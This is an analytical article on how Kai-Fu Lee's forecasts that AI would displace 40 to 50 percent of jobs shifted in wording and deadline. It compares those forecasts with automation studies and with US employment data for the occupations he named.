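# Kai-Fu Lee's forecasts of AI job displacement and how they have held up

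## What Lee predicted between 2017 and 2019

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist, has forecast since 2017 that artificial intelligence will displace 40 to 50 percent of jobs. In the best-known version, from January 2019, he told the American television program *60 Minutes* that AI would displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years. He had worded the forecast differently several times before then, and the differences affect what it would take for the forecast to come true.

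Lee moved from Taiwan to Tennessee as a boy, took up AI as a student at Columbia University in 1980 and wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon on speech recognition. He then held senior posts at Apple, Microsoft and Google, and ran Google's Chinese business until September 2009. That year he founded Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm in Beijing, and he has since founded an AI company, 01.AI. Klein (2017), in *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear*, reports that half of the $1.3 billion Sinovation had invested by then had gone into AI. Lee had funded 50 AI start-ups, according to the transcript of the *60 Minutes* segment, CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence* (the network first said 140, then corrected itself). According to the Computer History Museum, 80 percent of the AI companies in which Sinovation invests have replacing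 people as their main selling point. Lee therefore knows the technology and its customers at first hand, and he stands to make money if employers do what he forecasts.

Lee's forecasts depend on four terms. A job is *displaced* when a machine has replaced the worker. It is *displaceable* when machines could do it, even if no employer has made the switch. A *task* is one of the activities that make up a job, and a machine may take over some tasks and leave the job in place. In a 2018 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee supposed that AI would take over 60 percent of a teacher's work, such as exams, homework and pronunciation drills, and he expected the teacher to stay on as a mentor. *Net unemployment* is the unemployment left after new jobs and rehiring have offset some of the jobs lost. A country could have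 half its tasks open to automation, a tenth of its jobs displaced and almost no change in unemployment.

### 2017: half of all jobs, in ten years

Lee gave an early version of his forecast to the business channel CNBC in April 2017, saying that AI "will probably replace 50% of human jobs" while also creating great wealth and wiping out poverty. His words, as quoted by Ma (2024) in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, give no deadline. LondonLovesBusiness' *Robots to replace 50 per cent of jobs within 10 years* (2017), which covered the interview on 30 April, gives a ten-year limit, but only in the outlet's own words. According to Ma, Lee added the ten-year limit later. It is therefore unclear whether the deadline in the April coverage came from Lee or from a reporter.

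That point matters less because Lee set the same deadline himself within weeks, in a speech to Columbia's graduating engineers on 15 May 2017. The full text survives. Lee (2017), in *An Engineer's Guide to the Artificial Intelligence Galaxy*, predicted an "Age of Confusion" in ten years, "because AI will replace half of human jobs". He said 2027 would be the best of times for those who embraced AI and possibly the worst for those who missed it. Columbia Engineering's own account, *Moving On Up* (2017), reported a far smaller number, tens of millions of disrupted jobs over the next decade.

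The Columbia version has no qualifier about technical capability. Lee spoke of people becoming depressed as they lost their jobs, so he plainly meant that workers would be displaced, not just that they could be. He also told the engineers to take the dates seriously. He said he had extrapolated from known algorithms and the real workforce, and that anyone who doubted him should consider the money that SoftBank, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook were putting behind AI. Still, he did not predict that half of humanity would be out of work. He thought displaced workers could move into jobs that depend on human warmth, such as tour guide, bartender or a new kind of doctor whose main work is to listen and encourage.

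In *The Future of AI*, Sinovation Ventures' transcript of a 2017 panel discussion, the moderator John Markoff praises Lee's courage in attaching years to his predictions and suggests coming back in 2022 to check them. Markoff also asked why the effects had not shown up already, given that some 146 million Americans were in work, more than ever before, and the rate at which old occupations vanished and new ones appeared was at a historic low. Lee talked mostly about productivity, which he thought was flat because so many jobs were boring. He said AI would remove most of those jobs completely, but this did not explain why it had not yet begun to do so.

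By the autumn, Lee was making a much weaker forecast. Klein reports that at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 1 November 2017, Lee said that "AI can do 50% of current job tasks in next 10-15 years". The share was still half, but it now referred to tasks AI "can do" rather than jobs it would "replace", and the deadline extended to 2032. This forecast could come true without any job losses if AI could do half of each worker's tasks but employers kept all their staff.

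Lee had not settled on the weaker form, however. Twelve days later he was back on CNBC, and Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner* reported him as saying that AI would take over half of all human jobs within the next decade. This is a paraphrase, and the reporter could easily have changed "tasks" to "jobs", but it matches what Lee had said in his own words at Columbia in May.

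### 2018: tasks, then technical capability

In *Tech companies should stop pretending AI won’t destroy jobs* (2018), an article he wrote for MIT Technology Review in February, Lee again discusses tasks, arguing that it will "soon be obvious" that AI and robots can do half of our job tasks better than people, at almost no cost. He gives no year. He considers the objection that machines will replace many jobs only in part and that companies will find other work for the affected staff, but replies that even if this is true, it will not stop the inevitable. The objection deserved a fuller answer, because it concerns the difference between half of all tasks and half of all jobs. Lee comes closest to addressing this difference when he remarks that most jobs are routine and confined to a single domain, so a machine good at the tasks would be good at the whole job. He also calls it dangerous to assume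 that AI will create new jobs as earlier technologies did.

Lee made his fullest statement in *AI Superpowers*, his September 2018 book about the AI rivalry between China and the United States. The review site Mal Warwick on Books quotes his central estimate for the United States, which is that people will be "technically capable of automating 40 to 50 percent of jobs" there within ten to twenty years. The magazine Strategic Finance quotes another passage that gives the same share of US jobs but a single date, "within 15 years", and also describes what AI will "technically be able" to replace. Counted from publication, the first passage gives a range of 2028 to 2038 and the second gives 2033.

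James McGregor, a China business writer and friend of Lee's who read an advance copy, expected reviewers to overlook the word "technically" in Lee's estimate. In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, he stresses that the estimate concerns technical ability and that Lee does not predict catastrophe. AI and Faith's review, *AI Superpowers*, also notes that Lee does not expect actual job losses to reach the share that machines could automate, although he does expect more and more unemployed people to compete for fewer jobs and lose bargaining power.

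The New York Journal of Books review of *AI Superpowers* gives Lee's unemployment forecast as around 20 to 25 percent, roughly half the headline estimate. The reviewer is hostile and thinks computer scientists should leave economics to economists, so this paraphrase is better taken as an approximation than as Lee's exact wording. For comparison, American unemployment peaked at 24.9 percent in 1933, during the Great Depression, according to Strategic Finance.

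The same article compares Lee's headline estimate with the wrong kind of figure. His 40 to 50 percent is the share of jobs that a machine could do, but the article sets it against the 24.9 percent unemployment rate of 1933 and concludes that the Depression was only half as bad as what Lee considers possible. The proper comparison is with his unemployment forecast, which is close to the 1933 rate.

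Lee was less careful in conversation than in his book. In an interview about the book, IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said he feared that "about 50 percent of jobs in the world are in danger". The book had given a range with 50 percent as its upper end, applied it to one country, and qualified it with the word "technically". He added that whether the jobs would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years was "debatable", but that they would inevitably disappear. Thirty years from 2018 is 2048, so the forecast is hard to refute before then. It also fits poorly with the firm date of 2027 he had given the Columbia engineers a year earlier.

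### January 2019: "displaceable"

CBS publicized the strong version of Lee's 40 percent forecast before it broadcast the interview on Sunday 13 January 2019. The headline of its preview, CBS News' *Venture capitalist*, stated that AI "will displace" 40 percent of the world's jobs in as soon as 15 years. By 10 January, Reisinger (2019) had reported in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* that Lee believed robots would replace those jobs.

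Lee was more careful in print that same week. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood. Here's How We Can Protect Workers*, a *TIME* article dated 11 January, Lee (2019) wrote that AI was "technically capable of displacing hundreds of millions" of jobs in the next 15 years or so. This figure was also smaller, since 40 percent of the more than three billion people in work worldwide in 2019 would have been well over a billion. He listed kinds of work he considered safe, and he expected the largest of them, jobs that call for compassion, to help absorb the people displaced.

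On *60 Minutes*, the correspondent Scott Pelley asked Lee what sort of jobs people would lose to AI. Lee named drivers, chefs and waiters, described automated stores and restaurants, and said that within 15 years all this was "going to displace about 40 percent of the jobs" worldwide. Pelley repeated the claim as a question, and Lee replied, "I would say displaceable."

Pelley did not ask what the difference was, but asked what this would do to the fabric of society. Lee answered that human wisdom had always overcome such revolutions. He said the steam engine, the sewing machine and electricity had all displaced jobs, and "we've gotten over it". The problem with AI, he said, was that this 40 percent, "whether it is 15 or 25 years", was coming faster.

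Within about a minute, Lee had changed both the verb and the date. The change of verb matters more. If 40 percent of jobs will be *displaced* by 2034, employment records can settle whether he was right. If they will only be *displaceable* by then, the test is what machines can do, and Lee could be right even if every worker still had their job in 2034. The correction agrees with *AI Superpowers* and the *TIME* article, which is good reason to treat it as his considered view rather than a retreat under questioning. But he departed from it in his next answer, when he compared the 40 percent to jobs that the steam engine had actually displaced and said we would have to "get over" the loss, which makes little sense if the loss is hypothetical.

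The correction had little effect on the coverage. Three days after the broadcast, BigDATAwire's *AI to Displace 40% of World’s Jobs, Predicts ‘Oracle of AI’* (2019) still used "displace" in its headline.

### The deadlines side by side

Each deadline in the table runs from the date of Lee's statement. Where Lee spoke of "human jobs" without naming a country, the table lists the location as worldwide.

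| Date and occasion | Share | Unit | Place | Verb | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017, CNBC | 50% | jobs | world | replace | none in the quoted words; 2027 according to LondonLovesBusiness |
| May 2017, Columbia speech | half | jobs | world | replace | 2027 |
| 1 November 2017, MIT conference | 50% | tasks | not stated | can do | 2027 to 2032 |
| 13 November 2017, CNBC | half | jobs | world | take over (Futurism's paraphrase) | 2027 |
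| February 2018, *MIT Technology Review* | half | tasks | not stated | can do better | none ("soon") |
| September 2018, *AI Superpowers* | 40 to 50% | jobs | US | technically capable of automating | 2028 to 2038; 2033 in another passage |
| 2018, *IEEE Spectrum* | about 50% | jobs | world | in danger, will disappear | 2033 to 2048 |
| 11 January 2019, *TIME* | hundreds of millions | jobs | not stated | technically capable of displacing | about 2034 |
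| 13 January 2019, CBS | about 40% | jobs | world | displace, corrected to displaceable | 2034, or 2044 at "25 years" |

Lee made several different forecasts, and evidence for one need not support another. A machine that can do half of the tasks in American offices is relevant to what Lee said at MIT in November 2017, but it is little evidence of whether half the world's workers have lost their jobs. People who repeat the forecasts tend to combine the strongest verb with whichever date suits them.

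Lee's forecast that half of all jobs would go within ten years is the only one due soon. Counted from the Columbia speech, its deadline is May 2027, five months after the time of writing, and Lee accepted the 2027 date when *Fortune* put it to him in 2024. It is also the hardest to reinterpret, because he spoke there of people losing their jobs. The MIT claim was about tasks, and its deadline ranges from 2027 to 2032. The CBS forecast has at least seven more years to run.

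## How Lee reached his figures, and how they compare with other estimates

*The Future of Employment*, a working paper published in 2013, four years before Lee's first forecast, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, wrote it at the University of Oxford and later published a journal version (Frey and Osborne 2017). Most later estimates, including the one on which Lee built his own, reuse their judgements about which jobs machines can do.

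### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by the tasks, skills and abilities they require. They merged some of its 903 entries to fit the official job classification and dropped those without data. That left 702 occupations, which employed about 138 million people in 2010.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers then read the descriptions of 70 of these occupations and labelled each one 1 for automatable or 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought the best current equipment, given enough data, could do all its tasks. They chose the 70 they felt most confident about.

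They needed a rule for the other 632. They thought three "bottlenecks" still limited what machines could do, and they used nine O*NET ratings to represent them: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces for perception and manipulation; originality and fine arts for creativity; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others for social intelligence. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and open-heart surgery of a high one.

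A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, then worked out how the nine ratings went with the 70 labels. It computes a score *f* from an occupation's ratings and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the score rises. Frey and Osborne tried a simple linear model for *f*, but a more flexible one (a Gaussian process) did better because it allows one rating to matter more when another is high. They tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time.

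That is a good result, but the classifier was reproducing the researchers' opinions. They had no outcomes to test it against, since most of the technology was not yet in wide use. If they had misjudged the 70 occupations in some consistent way, the classifier would have learned the mistake and applied it to the other 632.

Finally, they sorted the occupations by probability. Those above 0.7 employed 47 percent of American workers, or about 65 million people. Those between 0.3 and 0.7 employed 19 percent, and the rest 33 percent. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff, factory workers and a surprising number of people in sales and services. Because of the cut-off, an occupation's entire workforce counts toward the 47 percent if it scores 0.71 but not if it scores 0.69.

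Frey and Osborne described these jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Their 47 percent is therefore an estimate of jobs that could be displaced, like Lee's figure after he corrected himself on *60 Minutes*.

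### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Three years later the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, commissioned a new estimate. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines take over tasks, not occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of those clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

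They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do on the job. They matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and estimated how those probabilities varied with the workers' reported tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. The survey's job codes were too broad for an exact match, so they started with several candidate probabilities for each respondent and repeatedly adjusted the weights to favor those that best fitted the person's answers. They then used the estimated relationship to predict a probability for each worker. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability of 70 percent or higher. That share also averaged 9 percent across 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

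Scoring whole occupations rather than individual workers can change the number of jobs counted as high risk, even when the jobs and the technology are the same. Suppose 100,000 people work as claims clerks. Of these, 20,000 only process forms, and the probability that a machine could do their work is 98 percent. The other 80,000 also meet customers, which lowers the probability to 68 percent. The average for the occupation is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 68 = 74 percent. If a researcher scores the occupation as a whole, all 100,000 jobs are at high risk, because 74 percent is above the 70 percent threshold. If the researcher scores each worker, only 20,000 are.

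The lower count is also sensitive to the threshold, because 80,000 of the clerks are two points below it. Similarly, in the real data, Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near the two extremes, while those of Arntz and colleagues are closer to the middle, with many below 70 percent.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC suspected that the method itself had caused this. Its *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) reproduced the earlier result from the same survey, then added data and used its own algorithm. PwC agreed that looking at tasks lowers the estimate somewhat, but it put 38 percent of American jobs at potential high risk by the early 2030s, along with 35 percent in Germany, 30 percent in the United Kingdom and 21 percent in Japan. The choice between occupations and tasks therefore cannot explain the whole gap between 47 and 9 percent, because PwC and Arntz and colleagues both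 looked at tasks, with the same survey and the same 70 percent threshold, and PwC's American figure is about four times as high.

The OECD published another estimate in 2018, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*, which used a finer classification of occupations and kept closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. It put 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries above the 70 percent threshold, or more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Another 32 percent of jobs had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent. A 50 percent threshold would therefore have raised the headline figure to 46 percent, and the study would probably not have been reported as reassuring.

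McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) estimated how much work could be automated instead of how many jobs. The often-repeated figure of 800 million jobs comes from the upper end of its range, at which automation could take over as much as 30 percent of the world's work by 2030, as reported in Futurism's *McKinsey Finds Automation Could Eradicate a Third of America’s Workforce by 2030*.

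| Estimate | Share | Unit | Place | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% | jobs in occupations above 70% probability | US | unspecified, perhaps 10 to 20 years |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 9% | workers at 70% probability or more | US; same average for 21 countries | as Frey and Osborne |
| PwC, 2017 | 38% | jobs at 70% probability or more | US | early 2030s |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2017 | up to 30% | work done | world | 2030 |
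| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018 | 14% | jobs above 70% probability | 32 countries | as Frey and Osborne |

Apart from McKinsey's, all of these estimates build on the expert assessment that Frey and Osborne organised in 2013, so they are not independent assessments of what machines can do. The estimates differ mostly in how they extend that one set of expert opinions to millions of workers. The results depend heavily on the algorithm and the threshold, so their wide range is unsurprising.

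The OECD later checked its 14 percent estimate against changes in employment between 2012 and 2019. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reported that employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than others. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk of any occupation and the second-fastest growth. The risk scores therefore helped somewhat to predict which occupations would grow slowly, but a high score did not mean that jobs would disappear. The study covered seven years, well short of the two decades Frey and Osborne had allowed, and that period ended before generative AI.

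### How Lee got to nearly half

In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said that economists and think tanks expected AI, automation and software to displace between 9 and about 46 percent of jobs over the next ten or twelve years. The lower figure matches Arntz and colleagues' result, and the upper one is one percentage point below Frey and Osborne's. But neither group had estimated how many jobs would be displaced or set so short a deadline. Lee said he tended to go with the higher numbers because he thought many think tanks had overlooked two factors.

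One was that the United States and China were both advancing the technology. Lee thought the United States led in research, while China had more engineers who could apply known methods, fiercer entrepreneurs and far more data. He roughly estimated that a Chinese company would collect ten times as much data as an equally skilled and funded American one. Such competition is a stronger reason to expect automation sooner than to expect more of it, because the studies were already estimating what machines could do, whichever country built them.

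Lee also said that think tanks counted only what he calls *one-to-one replacement*, in which a machine takes over a particular worker's job, such as one robot for one cashier. He mentioned a $300,000 dishwashing machine from a company Sinovation had backed, and said a restaurant that employed five dishwashers would recover the money in a year and a half. That assumes each worker costs $40,000 a year. At $25,000, it would take almost two and a half years. Whether a restaurant actually replaces its dishwashers depends on such calculations, which Frey and Osborne deliberately left out.

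Lee thought the studies missed what he calls *ground-up disruption*, in which a new AI-based business with few workers takes customers from firms that employ many. His example was a lending app that Sinovation had funded. The customer enters a few details and lets the app collect data from the phone, and the app decides on the loan in about two seconds. Its decision is based partly on the phone's battery level, which is slightly correlated with repayment. Lee said the app had a much lower default rate than banks, and that loan officers' jobs would disappear to the extent that such apps spread.

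The task-based studies do not capture jobs lost when a new competitor makes the work unnecessary. Arntz and colleagues treated face-to-face contact as a sign that a job was hard to automate, and a loan officer who meets borrowers all day would be rated that way. But a lending app removes the need for the meeting, and the bank may lose the customer without having automated anything itself. Frey and Osborne considered a similar possibility, that work can be simplified until a machine can do it. They described how Kiva Systems avoided the problem of robot navigation by sticking bar codes on warehouse floors, and they tried to allow for such simplifications when they labelled the 70 occupations. They did not try to estimate what happens when a competitor with hardly any staff enters the market.

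In *AI Superpowers*, Lee used PwC's figure of 38 percent as the share of American jobs open to one-to-one replacement, then added about 10 percentage points for ground-up disruption. The total is 48 percent, near the top of his range of 40 to 50 percent.

Lee arrived at the 10 points by judgement rather than with a model. He did not list the industries behind them or count their workers, so a reader cannot tell why the number should be 10 and not 3 or 20. He may also have counted some jobs twice. Adding the 10 points to the 38 percent makes sense only if disruption hits jobs outside the 38 percent, but his own examples were lending and fast food, and PwC had already put 32 percent of British jobs in finance and insurance and about 26 percent of those in accommodation and food service at high risk. Lee's experience as an investor gives him good grounds to think that ground-up disruption happens,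 but it is much weaker evidence of how many jobs are at risk across a whole economy, because an investor mostly meets the companies that are trying to do it.

### McAfee's objections and Lee's answer

Preston McAfee, a former chief economist of Microsoft and Yahoo who had also worked at Google, warmly recommended Lee's book but disagreed with much of it. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, he wrote that Lee defends his claims "primarily with anecdotes" and that Lee's unemployment forecast depends on AI spreading faster than it is likely to.

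McAfee pointed out that the most successful uses of AI at the time were recommendations, advertising and customer service chat, all of which go wrong regularly. Companies put up with the errors because a bad search result wastes only a few seconds, whereas a driving error can kill someone. He added that vandals can deliberately fool AI systems, and that email providers had fought spammers for decades without winning because each better filter led to cleverer spam. He therefore expected AI to spread slowly wherever failure has serious consequences, and he thought Lee's talk of Uber without drivers "in a couple of years" was far too optimistic.

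He also saw "no apparent end of demand" for work. People want a great many things done, he reasoned, so displaced workers can do something else. This objection is about net unemployment and doesn't contradict Lee's estimate of displaceable jobs, since machines could replace workers in 40 percent of today's jobs while employers filled as many new ones.

McAfee thought the important question was how much skill workers need to use a technology. A bulldozer replaces hundreds of people with shovels but needs a driver more skilled than any of them, which tends to raise wages. A calculator lets a shop hire cashiers who can't do arithmetic, so wages tend to fall. Lee had described AI as good at one narrow domain at a time and perhaps centuries away from general intelligence. McAfee thought this sounded like a tool for experts such as tax advisers, not a replacement for them.

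Lee responds to the argument from past technologies, for example on *60 Minutes*, by saying that people have only about one generation to adjust this time. When change is slow, much of the adjustment can come from new workers, as the children of weavers or farmhands choose other trades, but faster change forces people such as a 45-year-old loan officer to switch occupations. Lee recommended caring jobs to such people, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that these jobs would remain a good stopgap for at least a couple of decades.

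The reply partly answers McAfee's point about demand, because new work is little help to people who cannot move into it in time. It does not answer his point about costly errors, which is a reason to doubt that the change will be so fast. Workers can also adjust in less than a generation by keeping their jobs and doing different things in them. Arntz and colleagues noted that most of the adjustment to earlier computers happened this way, within occupations.

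### What generative AI changed

Several of these arguments assumed AI was more limited than it is now. In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought social intelligence was difficult for machines even in plain text, and noted that chat programs kept failing to pass as human in an annual contest. They also thought highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made large language models widely known. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and program.

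Frey and Osborne reconsidered their bottlenecks to automation in a 2023 essay, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They concluded that the new systems had made progress in creative work and in social interaction on a screen, but that dealing with people in person and handling objects in untidy surroundings remained hard for machines. The OECD's update, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), came out two weeks after ChatGPT. It found that even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable, and that highly skilled occupations were still safer.

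McAfee's tax adviser now looks less secure, because McAfee assumed that AI was narrow, and a single language model now works across many domains. Lee also assumed this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI research had produced only one real breakthrough in 62 years, deep learning, and that he did not know how likely another was within the next ten years. His forecast assumed that companies would apply existing technology, so later progress makes his estimate of what machines can do easier to reach than he had expected.

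In 2018, Lee also disagreed with the older studies about who is most at risk. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-paid, poorly educated workers, and PwC put 46 percent of the least educated British workers at high risk but only 12 percent of graduates. According to McAfee's summary of the book, Lee expected office workers to suffer more than manual workers, mainly because robots are difficult and expensive to build.

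## What has happened to the jobs he named

Lee expected AI to hit office workers harder than manual workers, and he named enough specific jobs to check his forecasts against employment records. He listed truck driving, telemarketing, dishwashing, fruit picking and assembly-line work in an interview with IEEE Spectrum. He added customer service and reception work in an article for MIT Technology Review, and chefs and waiters on *60 Minutes*. He also expected lending apps to replace loan officers and automated shops to replace cashiers.

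The May 2018 figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2019), and the May 2025 figures, the newest, come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The second column gives the probability of automation that Frey and Osborne computed from each occupation's skill ratings.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | US jobs, May 2018 | US jobs, May 2025 | Change |
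|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 164,160 | 58,430 | −64.4% |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3,635,550 | 3,089,410 | −15.0% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 94% | 2,582,410 | 2,270,910 | −12.1% |
| Loan officers | 98% | 304,950 | 274,330 | −10.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | 2,871,400 | 2,595,750 | −9.6% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 504,770 | 477,450 | −5.4% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | 1,340,810 | 1,409,890 | +5.2% |
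| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 1,800,330 | 2,062,040 | +14.5% |
| All occupations | | 144,733,270 | 155,495,730 | +7.4% |

Six of the eight occupations shrank while total employment grew. Together the eight lost about 970,000 jobs, or 7 percent, and cashiers accounted for more than half of that loss. Only telemarketing, already a small occupation, shrank by more than 40 percent. Frey and Osborne's probabilities don't predict the size of the changes well. Frey and Osborne put customer service representatives well below their high-risk line, yet that job shrank about as much as loan officers did. Employment of restaurant cooks grew, although they had given the job a 96 percent probability of automation.

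Two other jobs on Lee's list changed less. The number of assemblers of all kinds fell by 1.6 percent, to 1.8 million. The number of crop workers fell by 7.6 percent, but the Bureau's survey leaves out most farms, so that figure is weak evidence about fruit pickers. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, including truckers who own their trucks and most Uber drivers.

The survey's estimates lag behind changes in employment because each one pools three years of employers' answers. The May 2025 figures include answers from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bureau also changed its estimation method between the two dates, so differences of a few percent are weak evidence of real change.

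AI may not have caused even the larger falls. Mortgage rates rose from about 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 8 percent in late 2023, and people borrow and refinance less when rates are that high. That alone could explain the drop in the number of loan officers. The number of loan interviewers and clerks, who collect and check applicants' details, fell much further, by 26 percent. Higher rates hurt them too, but one would expect a gap that large if software had taken over the paperwork and left people to deal with the borrowers.

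### The Bureau's own test

Some of these jobs were shrinking long before modern AI, so a decline since 2018 proves little unless it is faster than before. In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel looked for such an acceleration in 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Earlier computers probably had little effect on ten of them, including truck drivers and fast food workers. The other 17, including telemarketers, cashiers and loan officers, had already been affected by office software, online shopping and offshoring.

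Handel compared how the occupations grew in 1999–2009 and in 2008–2018, then added the Bureau's projections for 2019–2029. The later periods mostly did not look worse, as they should have if AI and robots had started to remove jobs faster. The first ten occupations grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as all jobs. The other 17 grew by 2.7 percent. He concluded that the data gave little support to the idea that job loss was accelerating generally.

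Handel compared these trends with what he called Frey and Osborne's forecast of a 47 percent decline in jobs over 20 years. He misread their figure, which was not a forecast of job losses. Lee did predict losses in his speech at Columbia, so Handel's results are a bigger problem for Lee's forecast. An occupation that loses 47 percent of its jobs in 20 years shrinks by about a quarter each decade. Handel found that only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of jobs, had shrunk that fast between 1999 and 2018.

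His historical data stop before generative AI, and for the years after 2019 he relied on the Bureau's projections. The Bureau expected customer service jobs to fall by 2 percent over the decade to 2029, cashier jobs by 7 percent and telemarketing jobs by 14 percent, but all three had fallen much further by May 2025. It also expected almost no growth in the number of heavy truck drivers, which has risen by about a seventh. The projections start a year later than the table and include the self-employed, but those differences cannot explain such large gaps. Frey and Osborne had complained that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology. For telephone and checkout work the complaint now looks fair, although the pandemic also pushed shoppers online.

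The Bureau of Labor Statistics still projects gradual change. Its occupational profile *Cashiers* projects that cashier jobs will fall by another 10 percent between 2024 and 2034. WageDex, which republishes the Bureau's projections, lists a fall of 5.5 percent for customer service representatives and under 1 percent for waiters. Total employment is projected to grow by 3.1 percent over the same decade, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025).

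### Drivers

Lee's forecast for drivers was unusually specific. In MIT Technology Review in February 2018, he recalled telling an Uber driver that autonomous vehicles would take his job in 15 to 20 years. He wrote that a driver in China would have about ten years, or 15 with luck. Counted from 2018, those estimates give 2033 to 2038 for the United States and 2028 to 2033 for China.

Lee expected China to adopt driverless vehicles first, partly because its government was building infrastructure for them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations about a new city the size of Chicago with one road level for cars and another for pedestrians. American truckers were asking President Trump to stop driverless tests on highways.

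Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gives more than half a million rides a week. According to its own published analyses, its cars are involved in roughly 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Lee had guessed that driverless cars would be about 80 percent better than people five years after their launch. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, so by the company's numbers his guess was close.

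Driverless freight started later than driverless taxis. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it had put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Even trucks that drove themselves reliably on freeways would not replace every trucker. Handel points out that people often count three million American truck drivers as vulnerable, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks. Some of those, such as cement truck drivers, do not drive long distances.

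Half a million rides a week is also a small share of the whole occupation's work. If a full-time taxi driver carries 50 fares a week, Waymo does the work of about 10,000 drivers. American employers had 4.37 million motor vehicle drivers in May 2025, nearly 7 percent more than in 2018, and that count leaves out most of the Uber drivers Waymo competes with.

The combined number of bus, taxi and shuttle drivers and chauffeurs fell 4 percent between 2018 and 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The figures for taxi drivers alone are not comparable, because the Bureau changed its categories. It counted 207,920 "taxi drivers and chauffeurs" in 2018 and 41,050 taxi drivers in 2025, but in between it moved chauffeurs into a new category with shuttle drivers, some of whom it had previously counted as bus drivers.

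In China, Baidu told investors in November 2025 that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week. Waymo's larger figure is a year newer, so comparing the two does not show which country leads, but it also shows no sign of the five-year head start that Lee expected China to have. His dates for the United States are still possible. His earliest date for China is little more than a year away, and millions of people there drive for a living.

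### Call centers

Telemarketing is the one job on Lee's list that has come close to disappearing, and it was already declining before he named it. American employers had 485,700 telemarketers in 1999 and 307,700 in 2009, by Handel's figures. The number fell by an average of 4.5 percent a year from 1999 to 2009, 6.7 percent a year from 2009 to 2018, and 13.7 percent a year from 2018 to 2025. The national Do Not Call list, which opened in 2003, and offshoring both reduced telemarketing jobs before AI could have. Still, the annual rate of decline has roughly doubled since Lee named the job, and automated calling may be part of the reason.

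The decline in customer service jobs is more telling because their number was growing fast when Lee made his forecast. It rose 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, almost twice what the Bureau had projected, and has since fallen by nearly 10 percent.

Some of that work has gone abroad. Employment in Philippine call centers nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. AI may have helped the work move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. The article compares this with an early AI translation feature on eBay, which raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at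 Cornell, suggested that the industry may have survived because AI is not good enough yet.

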